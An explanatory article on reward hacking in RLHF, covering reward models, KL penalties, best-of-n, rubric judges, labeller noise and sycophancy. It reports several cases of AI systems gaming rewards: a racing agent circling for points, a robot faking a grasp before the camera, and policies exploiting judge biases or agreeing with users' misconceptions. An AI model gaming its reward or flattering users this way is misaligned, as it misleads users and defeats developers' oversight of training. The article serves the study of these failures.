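# Reward hacking in RLHF: learning goals that are hard to write down, and the limits of KL penalties

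## How RLHF works and what reward hacking means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, chiefly language models, towards goals that people can judge but cannot easily write as a formula. Developers ask people which of two outputs is better, train a second network to predict their answers, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, credit the method with a central role in models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. A known weakness is that the second network only approximates human judgement, so a model that trains against it for long enough can keep scoring higher while its output gets worse.

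### Language models as policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole response gives the probability of that response. In symbols, for a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × …

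Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. In this field, a "policy" is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how a language model fits this definition, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action.

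A reward, r(x, y), is a number assigned to a response y to a prompt x. Training aims to raise the expected reward, the average over prompts and the model's responses to them. The training program samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the model slightly so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less. Suppose a model has only two possible responses to some prompt, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0, and gives each with probability 0.5. The expected reward is 0.5. If training raises the probability of A to 0.9, the expected reward rises to 0.9. The procedure needs only the scores, not examples of good answers, and it works the same way whether A scored 1 because it was good or because of a scoring mistake.

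### The three stages, on one post

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. In one sample post, a 20-year-old man is nervous about his first date and wants tips. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach.

**Fine-tuning on example answers.** The team started with a model trained to predict the next token on a large body of text. They trained it further on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, from a filtered set of 123,169 posts. The result is the supervised baseline, also called the reference policy. For the beach post, the baseline with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) wrote a passable summary. It mentions the date, the beach and the request for advice, but leaves out that this is the man's first date. Stiennon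 and colleagues explain that training by imitation doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong synonym, and that it pushes the model towards the bad examples in the data as well as the good ones.

**Training a reward model.** Next, hired labellers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons and used them to train a reward model, a network that takes a post and a summary and returns a single score, the learned reward. The model is trained so that the summary people picked tends to score higher than the other. Comparisons work well here because, as Liu and colleagues note, people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

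**Optimising the policy against the reward model.** In the last stage, the model starts as a copy of the supervised baseline. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model's probabilities. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's account of the work, reports one million such rounds. The score includes a KL penalty, a deduction for drifting away from the baseline. No person reads the summaries during this stage, so only the reward model evaluates their quality. The trained 6.7-billion-parameter model summarised the beach post as a first ever date, mentioned the cycling, asked what to do and bring, and added that the writer was nervous and excited.

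Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times its size, the figure was 43%. Part of the improvement came from length. Labellers tended to like longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the models drifted to the longest length allowed. Correcting for this cut the preference rate of a larger feedback-trained model from 70% to 65%.

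### True reward and learned reward

The true reward is what the designers want, which nobody observes directly. In RLHF, the learned reward can differ from it in two ways. Labellers may pick something other than what the designers had in mind, and the reward model may then predict the labellers' choices wrongly. Ziegler and colleagues encountered the first problem. Their summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers rated the results highly, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate.

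The second gap is easier to study, because an experimenter can replace the people with a model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model, known as a gold reward model, in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. The gold model's scores stand in for the true reward, and researchers can easily collect thousands of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge, however, that such an experiment doesn't capture the first gap at all.

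OpenAI illustrates excessive optimisation with summaries of a post by a 28-year-old man who asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. One summary is sensible. Another begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", then gets worse and ends in abuse. The team found that labellers judged summaries to be better after light optimisation, but heavy optimisation made them worse than before. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

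### Reward hacking, over-optimisation and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The term is older than RLHF and also covers hand-written rewards. In a standard example, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. Over-optimisation is a narrower term for the stage of training when the learned reward still rises while the true reward falls. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as optimisation that makes the true objective "get better, then get worse".

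Goodhart's law is the general observation behind both: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues trace the modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin and the idea to earlier work, including Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

Authors define reward hacking and related terms differently. Gao and colleagues class over-optimisation as a special case of reward hacking, which they treat as another name for specification gaming. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses "reward hacking" and "reward overoptimization" for the same problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for something a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for the exploitation of a badly specified task once the model is in use. *Reward Hacking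 in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists all of these as synonyms or closely related terms, along with reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that produces its reward.

Some of the disagreement has more substance, because it concerns how bad the outcome must be. The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J₁(π) for the expected learned reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its expected true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there exist policies π and π′ such that

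J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy improves the score but makes the outcome worse. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the robot's reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1, so the rewards are hackable. A reward that counts both the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot's policy is deterministic. But if policies can assign any probabilities to actions, as a language model's can, they prove that a pair is safe only if the two rewards rank all policies alike or one of them is constant.

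That result is very general, but it shows only that a harmful path exists, not that training will follow it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related criticism that we can know a pair of rewards is hackable without knowing whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the standard too strict, since almost any usable reward fails it. Training on the exact negative of the true reward would make output worse, but they don't want to count this as hacking because that reward was never a reasonable stand-in. Their definition therefore starts from a base policy, which in RLHF is the supervised baseline. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, just as average traffic speed correlates with short commutes under ordinary driving. Hacking occurs when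 optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a looser definition, which counts it as reward hacking even if true quality merely stays flat while the learned reward climbs. Suppose a summariser's true quality starts at 0, rises to 1 and then falls to 0.5 while its learned reward keeps growing. It has over-optimised, but by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues it has not hacked its reward, because it still beats the baseline. Over-optimisation is therefore not always a special case of hacking. The distinction matters to developers because training this summariser for less time would have given a better result, while a summariser whose true quality had fallen below 0 would have been better left untrained.

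### KL divergence

Over-optimisation sets in as the policy moves away from its baseline, so researchers need a measure of how far it has moved. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy π and a baseline π₀, on a prompt x, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) × ln [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. For each response, the formula compares the new probability with the old one as a ratio, takes the natural logarithm, and weights the result by how often the policy now gives that response. The unit is the nat.

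The two-response model from earlier moved from 50/50 to 90/10. Its KL divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

Moving all the way to 100/0 would give a KL divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If a policy always gives a response that the baseline gives once in a thousand times, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. The divergence doesn't depend on whether the change raises or lowers the reward, so moving to 10/90 also gives 0.37 nats, even though the expected reward drops from 0.5 to 0.1.

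The divergence for a whole response adds up over its tokens. The final 6.7-billion-parameter summariser of Stiennon and colleagues ended 14 nats from its baseline. For a 48-token summary, that averages about 0.3 nats per token, slightly less than a shift from 50/50 to 90/10 at every token.

### Best-of-n

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training of the policy. A program draws n responses from the baseline, scores each with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. For the beach post, best-of-64 would mean sampling 64 summaries and showing the reader only the top-scoring one. Each time a user requests an answer, the system has to generate n responses instead of one.

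Selection changes the probabilities of what the reader sees, so best-of-n is itself a policy with its own distance from the baseline. Stiennon and colleagues give that distance as

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512. It grows slowly. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000 and reached only about 10 nats.

Even this mild procedure can over-optimise. Suppose that one baseline summary in a thousand is nonsense to which the reward model mistakenly gives its highest score. The chance that the sample contains such a summary is 0.8% with n = 8 and 63% with n = 1,000, and the program selects one whenever it appears. The reward model is the same in both cases, but a larger search is more likely to find its mistakes. Developers therefore cannot tell from a reward model's accuracy on ordinary summaries how far to trust it once they train a model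 to maximise its score.

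## Deciding whether a goal has to be learned from human judgement

Before collecting human comparisons, developers have to decide whether they need any. Writing the reward as a formula or using a verifier is cheaper where it works.

A written reward is a formula that uses things a program can measure, such as points in a game or the number of words a summary shares with a reference summary. It needs no labellers, and anyone can read it to see what it counts. A verifier checks an answer directly, for instance by running a unit test or comparing a number with the known solution. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes verifiers as especially effective in mathematics and programming, where an answer is clearly right or wrong. But verifiers cover only what a program can check. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) notes that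 training on verifiable answers ignores qualities such as style and topicality. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that even in mathematics, a correct final answer gives no information about the reasoning behind it. A model that reaches the right number through an invalid step still earns the full reward.

A learned reward can cover any quality that people recognise when they see it, but developers have to pay for labelling and end up with a network whose workings they cannot read. Developers who already have a formula they trust should usually use it instead. Ziegler and colleagues tested the learned approach in such a case, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the goal and as a substitute for human labellers. They needed 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons before training on the learned reward worked nearly as well as training on the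 classifier itself.

### A written reward that failed

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The team assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the course, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

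DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent on the way to a goal as well as at the end. Shaping is useful because an agent that starts by steering at random may never reach the finish line, and would then have nothing to learn from. But shaping can change which policy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based", meaning that each one is the change in some fixed measure of progress. If a boat gained a point for every metre forward and lost one for every metre back, a full circle would add nothing to its score, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave points again on every lap.

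A bonus for finishing might have fixed this game, but someone had to see the boat circling before they would know to add one. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to prevent the circling. The team also considered imitating human players, who mostly try to finish, and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. It warned that an inferred reward could also fail, because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant where the stakes are much higher.

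### Recognising a goal without writing it down

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. Imitation is of little use, for instance, when a robot's body is nothing like a human's. One of their examples was teaching Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips.

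A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. These choices trained a reward model, and Hopper, a simulated robot, trained on the model's scores while the person kept judging new clips. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and repeat. By then it had accumulated about 70 hours of experience, so a person could not have scored every moment of it.

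The team also tried writing a reward for the same task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints the result, a formula that multiplies the speed of backward rotation by

1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed.

The reward formula took two hours to write, and the robot trained on it did flip, but much less elegantly than the one trained on human feedback. The formula has no term for elegance, and it is hard to see what such a term would be. The comparison is informal, since the researchers themselves gave the feedback and judged the videos.

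The experiments on standard tasks are easier to measure because those tasks have a known reward, which the researchers could hide from the agent and use for grading. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons gave results close to those from training on the real reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than with the real reward, perhaps because the learned reward credited behaviour that usually leads to success. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. On Qbert the agent never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game are confusing to judge, and comparisons help only where people can tell which clip is better.

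Ziegler and colleagues found a similar advantage for text. In two style tasks, labellers read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" or the most "vividly descriptive". After training on 5,000 choices, the descriptive model wrote continuations like "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight", where the original model had written that there were no signs of anyone. Labellers preferred the trained models to the original 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made almost no difference.

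The more telling comparison is with a model that Ziegler and colleagues trained on the scores of their existing sentiment classifier, which had learned from Amazon reviews to tell positive from negative. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases, probably in large part because a favourable product review differs from a happy turn in a story. But the same pool of labellers had provided the training data, so the result mainly shows that the model learned their taste. When judging sentiment, the researchers and the labellers picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

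### What a learned reward can still get wrong

A reward learned from people's choices is limited by what those people can see. One simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Human feedback meant that nobody had to write a formula for grasping, but the developers still had to design a view that let evaluators judge the result.

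The learned reward can also miss part of a goal even when people's judgements are correct. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped, because people then judged the behaviour the agent had developed.

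A theorem by Skalse and colleagues sets a very high bar for how accurate a learned reward must be to be safe to maximise. A reward is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set earns the same expected reward, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. The theorem applies to sets that contain an open set. Roughly, such a set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. On such a set, *if two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial, they are equivalent*.

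Ranking individual responses correctly is not enough to meet this condition. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses:

| Response | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards rank A above B and B above C. One policy always gives B, and another gives A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time. The true reward is higher for always giving B (1 against 0.8), but the learned reward is higher for the mixture (0.8 against 0.5). Switching from B to the mixture therefore raises the learned reward but lowers the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The reward model's only mistake is that it underrates B. The mistake does no lasting harm here, because training to the limit on either reward leads to always giving A.

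The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of a policy's "visit counts", which record how often the policy takes each action in each state, usually with less weight on later steps. Each count is multiplied by the corresponding reward. Policies with equal expected reward therefore lie on flat surfaces in the space of visit counts. If the surfaces for two rewards lie at different angles, moving in some direction raises one expected reward and lowers the other, and an open set always leaves room to move that way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem as a special case of a broader result, using the directions in which each expected reward increases.

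Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Generating text with a length limit meets these assumptions if the state is the text so far. The theorem still holds when we consider only good policies, meaning those within any fixed margin of the highest possible learned reward, or only nearly deterministic ones.

When the set of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has another non-trivial reward that is unhackable against it but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Suppose the cleaning robot either cleans a room or doesn't, and the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, but the robot's reward counts each as 1. This simplification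 is safe. It would not be safe if the kitchen were worth 3, because the owner would prefer a clean kitchen (3) to a clean attic and bedroom (2.5), while the robot would score 1 for the kitchen and 2 for the other two rooms.

A real language model falls between these cases. Even with billions of parameters, a network cannot produce every possible assignment of probabilities to texts, so the policies it can reach are infinitely many but contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues give one example of such a set where a safe simplification exists and another where it doesn't, and leave the general question open. They also acknowledge that their definition counts some harmless cases as hackable. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but the robot is very unlikely to come across that policy. They advise using learned rewards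 to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment.

### Goals that leave something out

With stronger assumptions, one can say where optimisation ends up. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study goals that omit something people value. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of the attributes, and the machine optimises that goal towards the highest value it can reach.

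Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the goal because they are hard to measure. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, and no amount can fall below zero. If the system raises revenue and engagement together and takes the resources equally from the other two, the values change as follows:

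| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score on the stated goal | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete goal helps at first, because revenue and engagement start out too low. Further optimisation destroys more value than it creates, although the score keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the goal, and in every case the total value to users eventually fell below its starting level.

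The paper's main theorem requires that, for every level of value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns on every attribute can produce this condition. The theorem covers every continuous goal that omits an attribute and increases with each one it includes. If the condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising such a goal eventually brings the total value down to u or below, however low u is. Without compactness, this guarantee of loss fails for some incomplete goal. In the recommendation example, the loss stops at 14.1 only because diversity and well-being cannot drop below zero.

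The model assumes that optimisation never stops and that the attributes are listed explicitly, but real training does stop, and a learned reward needs no such list. Labellers can still omit an attribute by not checking it. If they never look up facts, accuracy has no effect on the reward, and the trained model can sacrifice it for qualities they do notice. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers to people drafting a contract, who also have to turn their intentions into terms that leave things out.

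Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to have the machine hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, provided the goal values the remaining attributes correctly. This is hard to arrange when nobody can list the unmentioned attributes. The second is for people to keep revising the goal so that it covers whatever they currently care about most. Small steps are then guaranteed to be improvements, as long as the machine doesn't waste resources and people can react before the machine has changed too much. Christiano and colleagues collect comparisons throughout training, which resembles the second remedy but lacks its guarantee.

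### Rubrics and model judges

Many newer systems work on tasks without a verifier and use few or no new human comparisons. Developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and a language model acting as judge decides which criteria an answer meets. For a medical question, the criteria might include naming the likely diagnosis and advising when to seek emergency care. In one version by Gunjal and colleagues, the reward is

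r(x, y) = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that met only the essential and optional criteria would score 1.3/2, or 0.65. A verifier is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, working from reference answers. In their best method, a judge saw the criteria and gave each answer one overall score from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, this improved results by up to a relative 31% over a judge that scored answers without criteria. Generic criteria applied to every prompt, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

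A smaller experiment on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations separates the effects of the rubric and the reference answer. Training on a judge's unaided scores gave 23.9%. Adding either a reference answer or a rubric written without one raised this to about 32%, and a rubric written from a reference answer gave 35.9%. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on somebody already having a good answer.

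*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* combines a model judge with verifier programs for checklist items that code can test exactly, such as whether a response contains a keyword. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these scores improved on all five benchmarks, while training on two existing reward models improved some results and worsened others. One of those reward models did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites work in which combining verifiers for closed problems with rubrics for open ones beat using either alone.

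Rubrics make the reward easier to read and correct, but they do not prevent reward hacking. In early runs of the checklist project, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. As with the boat, someone had to notice the behaviour before writing a rule against it. The team then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly.

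In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and had three stronger models from different companies regrade its answers. With the weaker of two training judges, GPT-4o-mini, the trained model increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. Among medical criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The judge's most common error was to credit a criterion that asked for two things when the answer contained only one. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

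A stronger judge did not solve the other problem. On medical questions, after training with that judge, the three regrading models favoured the trained policy over the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but favoured the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. In the rubrics the team examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. This pattern is close to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell would predict for a goal that leaves out accuracy and brevity, although Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence for the cause is correlational. They also ran each training setup only once, and the graders without a rubric are language models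 too.

The same imbalance makes the evidence for rubrics harder to interpret. Criteria that reward including something carry 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench, and the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving on that benchmark until the end of training. A model can therefore score higher on HealthBench while its answers get worse in ways the benchmark barely counts, so the gains that Gunjal and colleagues report there need support from other kinds of test. Their relative improvement of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, provides some support.

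Model judges can also have biases unrelated to the rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied such biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a 0.5 bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight setups, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it fell or stalled. A model trained on medical questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. The team suspects that no hacking appeared in the other two setups because the rewarded behaviour was too rare for the model to find in the time available. Models tended to exploit a bias sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, since ordinary training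 for good answers then reinforced the feature too. The bonus was large and artificial, so the experiment shows how a policy can exploit a biased judge but not how often this happens with ordinary judges.

Newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric that the policy optimises keeps changing. Because this only removes criteria, it cannot penalise a fault that the rubric does not cover. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair defects in the rubric before training.

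## Collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model

Errors can enter a learned reward at every step. Labellers may choose carelessly, or pick a response that looks good over one that is better. The responses they compare usually come from the supervised baseline, and the policy may later produce responses unlike any of them.

### How labellers compare responses

Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four responses at a time, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. They had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but this made the labellers' work hard to check. Two good labellers could use the scale differently, and ratings drifted as the model's output changed. If most ratings were 7s and 8s, a careless worker could also pass the checks with a simple strategy.

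Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, mixed in test items that several trusted workers had already agreed on, and dropped freelancers who did poorly on them. The project needed labels quickly, so by the time the company identified a poor labeller, some of that person's choices might already have been used in training.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe it as the canonical formulation. For two responses A and B to a prompt x, the probability that a person prefers A is

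P(A preferred to B) = e^r(x, A) / [e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B)].

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(x, A) shows that only the gap between the scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−gap), where gap = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

If A and B have the same score, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to average 0 over the original model's responses. They used the same formula for four-way choices, with four terms in the denominator.

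Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of the following loss over all comparisons:

loss = ln(1 + e^(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))).

The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. If A scores 1 higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller picks A and 1.31 when the labeller picks B. Suppose 73 out of 100 people pick A. The average loss is 0.58 if the score gap is 1, 0.69 if there is no gap, and 0.67 if the gap is 2. Minimising the loss therefore moves the gap towards the value at which the predicted probability of picking A matches how often people pick it.

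*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a label records which response someone preferred, but not why. The reward model can therefore lower its loss by using any feature that tends to accompany the chosen response. If labellers picked the longer response 60% of the time and the model could detect only length, it would minimise the loss by scoring the longer response ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, higher.

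### Too few or noisy labels

People often disagree about which response is best. Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on a sample of 100 four-way comparisons for each of two tasks, choosing happy story continuations and choosing summaries of Reddit posts. Two researchers picked the same option 62% of the time for stories and 61% for summaries. Agreement was 38% and 46% between two hired labellers, and 44% and 38% between a researcher and a labeller. Random guessing would give 25%. These figures come from the paper's appendix, but the main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers. Either way, the hired labellers' choices were much noisier than the researchers'.

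Labellers disagree partly out of carelessness, but careful labellers can also disagree about which faults are worse. For example, one summary may be accurate but leave out the main point, while another covers everything but gets a name wrong. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, since people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are real.

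Random mistakes weaken a learned reward without reversing it. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2, but one label in five is flipped by accident. A then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted gap shrinks to about 1.0. With enough labels, the network can still reliably learn that A is ahead. Gao and colleagues measured how much the number of comparisons matters once training begins. But extra labels do not help when many labellers make the same mistake.

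### Labels that record what looks good

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on 60,000 human choices, and the results show the effect of such a shared mistake. The summarisers copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

Copying does help with accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset for false statements, 26 and 29 of the copying models' summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a supervised model that paraphrased more. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the source, copied by a simple program, to the human-written summaries 97% and 89% of the time, which accuracy alone doesn't easily explain. The researchers'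 explanation is that copying is very easy to check, so labellers who mainly looked for it could work quickly. A reward model trained on those choices would give high scores to copying even if it predicted the labellers perfectly.

**Agreement with the user.** Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied what crowdworkers favored in hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which they chose the more helpful of two assistant replies. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those features alone. The predictions were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Any one feature changed a reply's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points.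 Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also helped a reply win.

The team also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2, which was trained on a mix of human and AI judgements. In each of 266 cases, a user stated a misconception, and the reward model scored a reply that agreed persuasively and replies that corrected the user. The agreeing reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time. The bare corrections gave no details, so the 95% partly reflects the reward model's tendency to score fuller answers higher. The agreeing replies were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts.

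Crowdworkers compared replies that agreed with a misconception to replies that corrected it with an explanation, and they became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery cannot account for their choices, because they did not hold the misconceptions themselves. They had no internet access, and some of the false replies convinced them.

Optimising against this reward model using best-of-n, with n up to 32, made the assistant less likely to shift its answers towards the user's beliefs or to repeat the user's mistakes. But reinforcement learning against it made the assistant more likely to repeat the user's mistakes and to praise work the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so human preferences are not its only cause. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on warmer conversations, without any preference training,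 increased five models' affirmation of false beliefs by about 40%.

Agreeing with the user is also often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far replies agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The model matched the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 test items. People chose the reply that agreed more with the user more often than the one that agreed less, by 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

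In hh-rlhf, the difference was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim but only 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. For those invalid claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This variation weakens the explanation that human labellers generally reward flattery, and suggests that the result depends heavily on who gives the labels and what they are asked to judge. Even a harmless-looking dataset can teach a reward model to give credit for agreement itself, because agreement and quality go together when most users are right.

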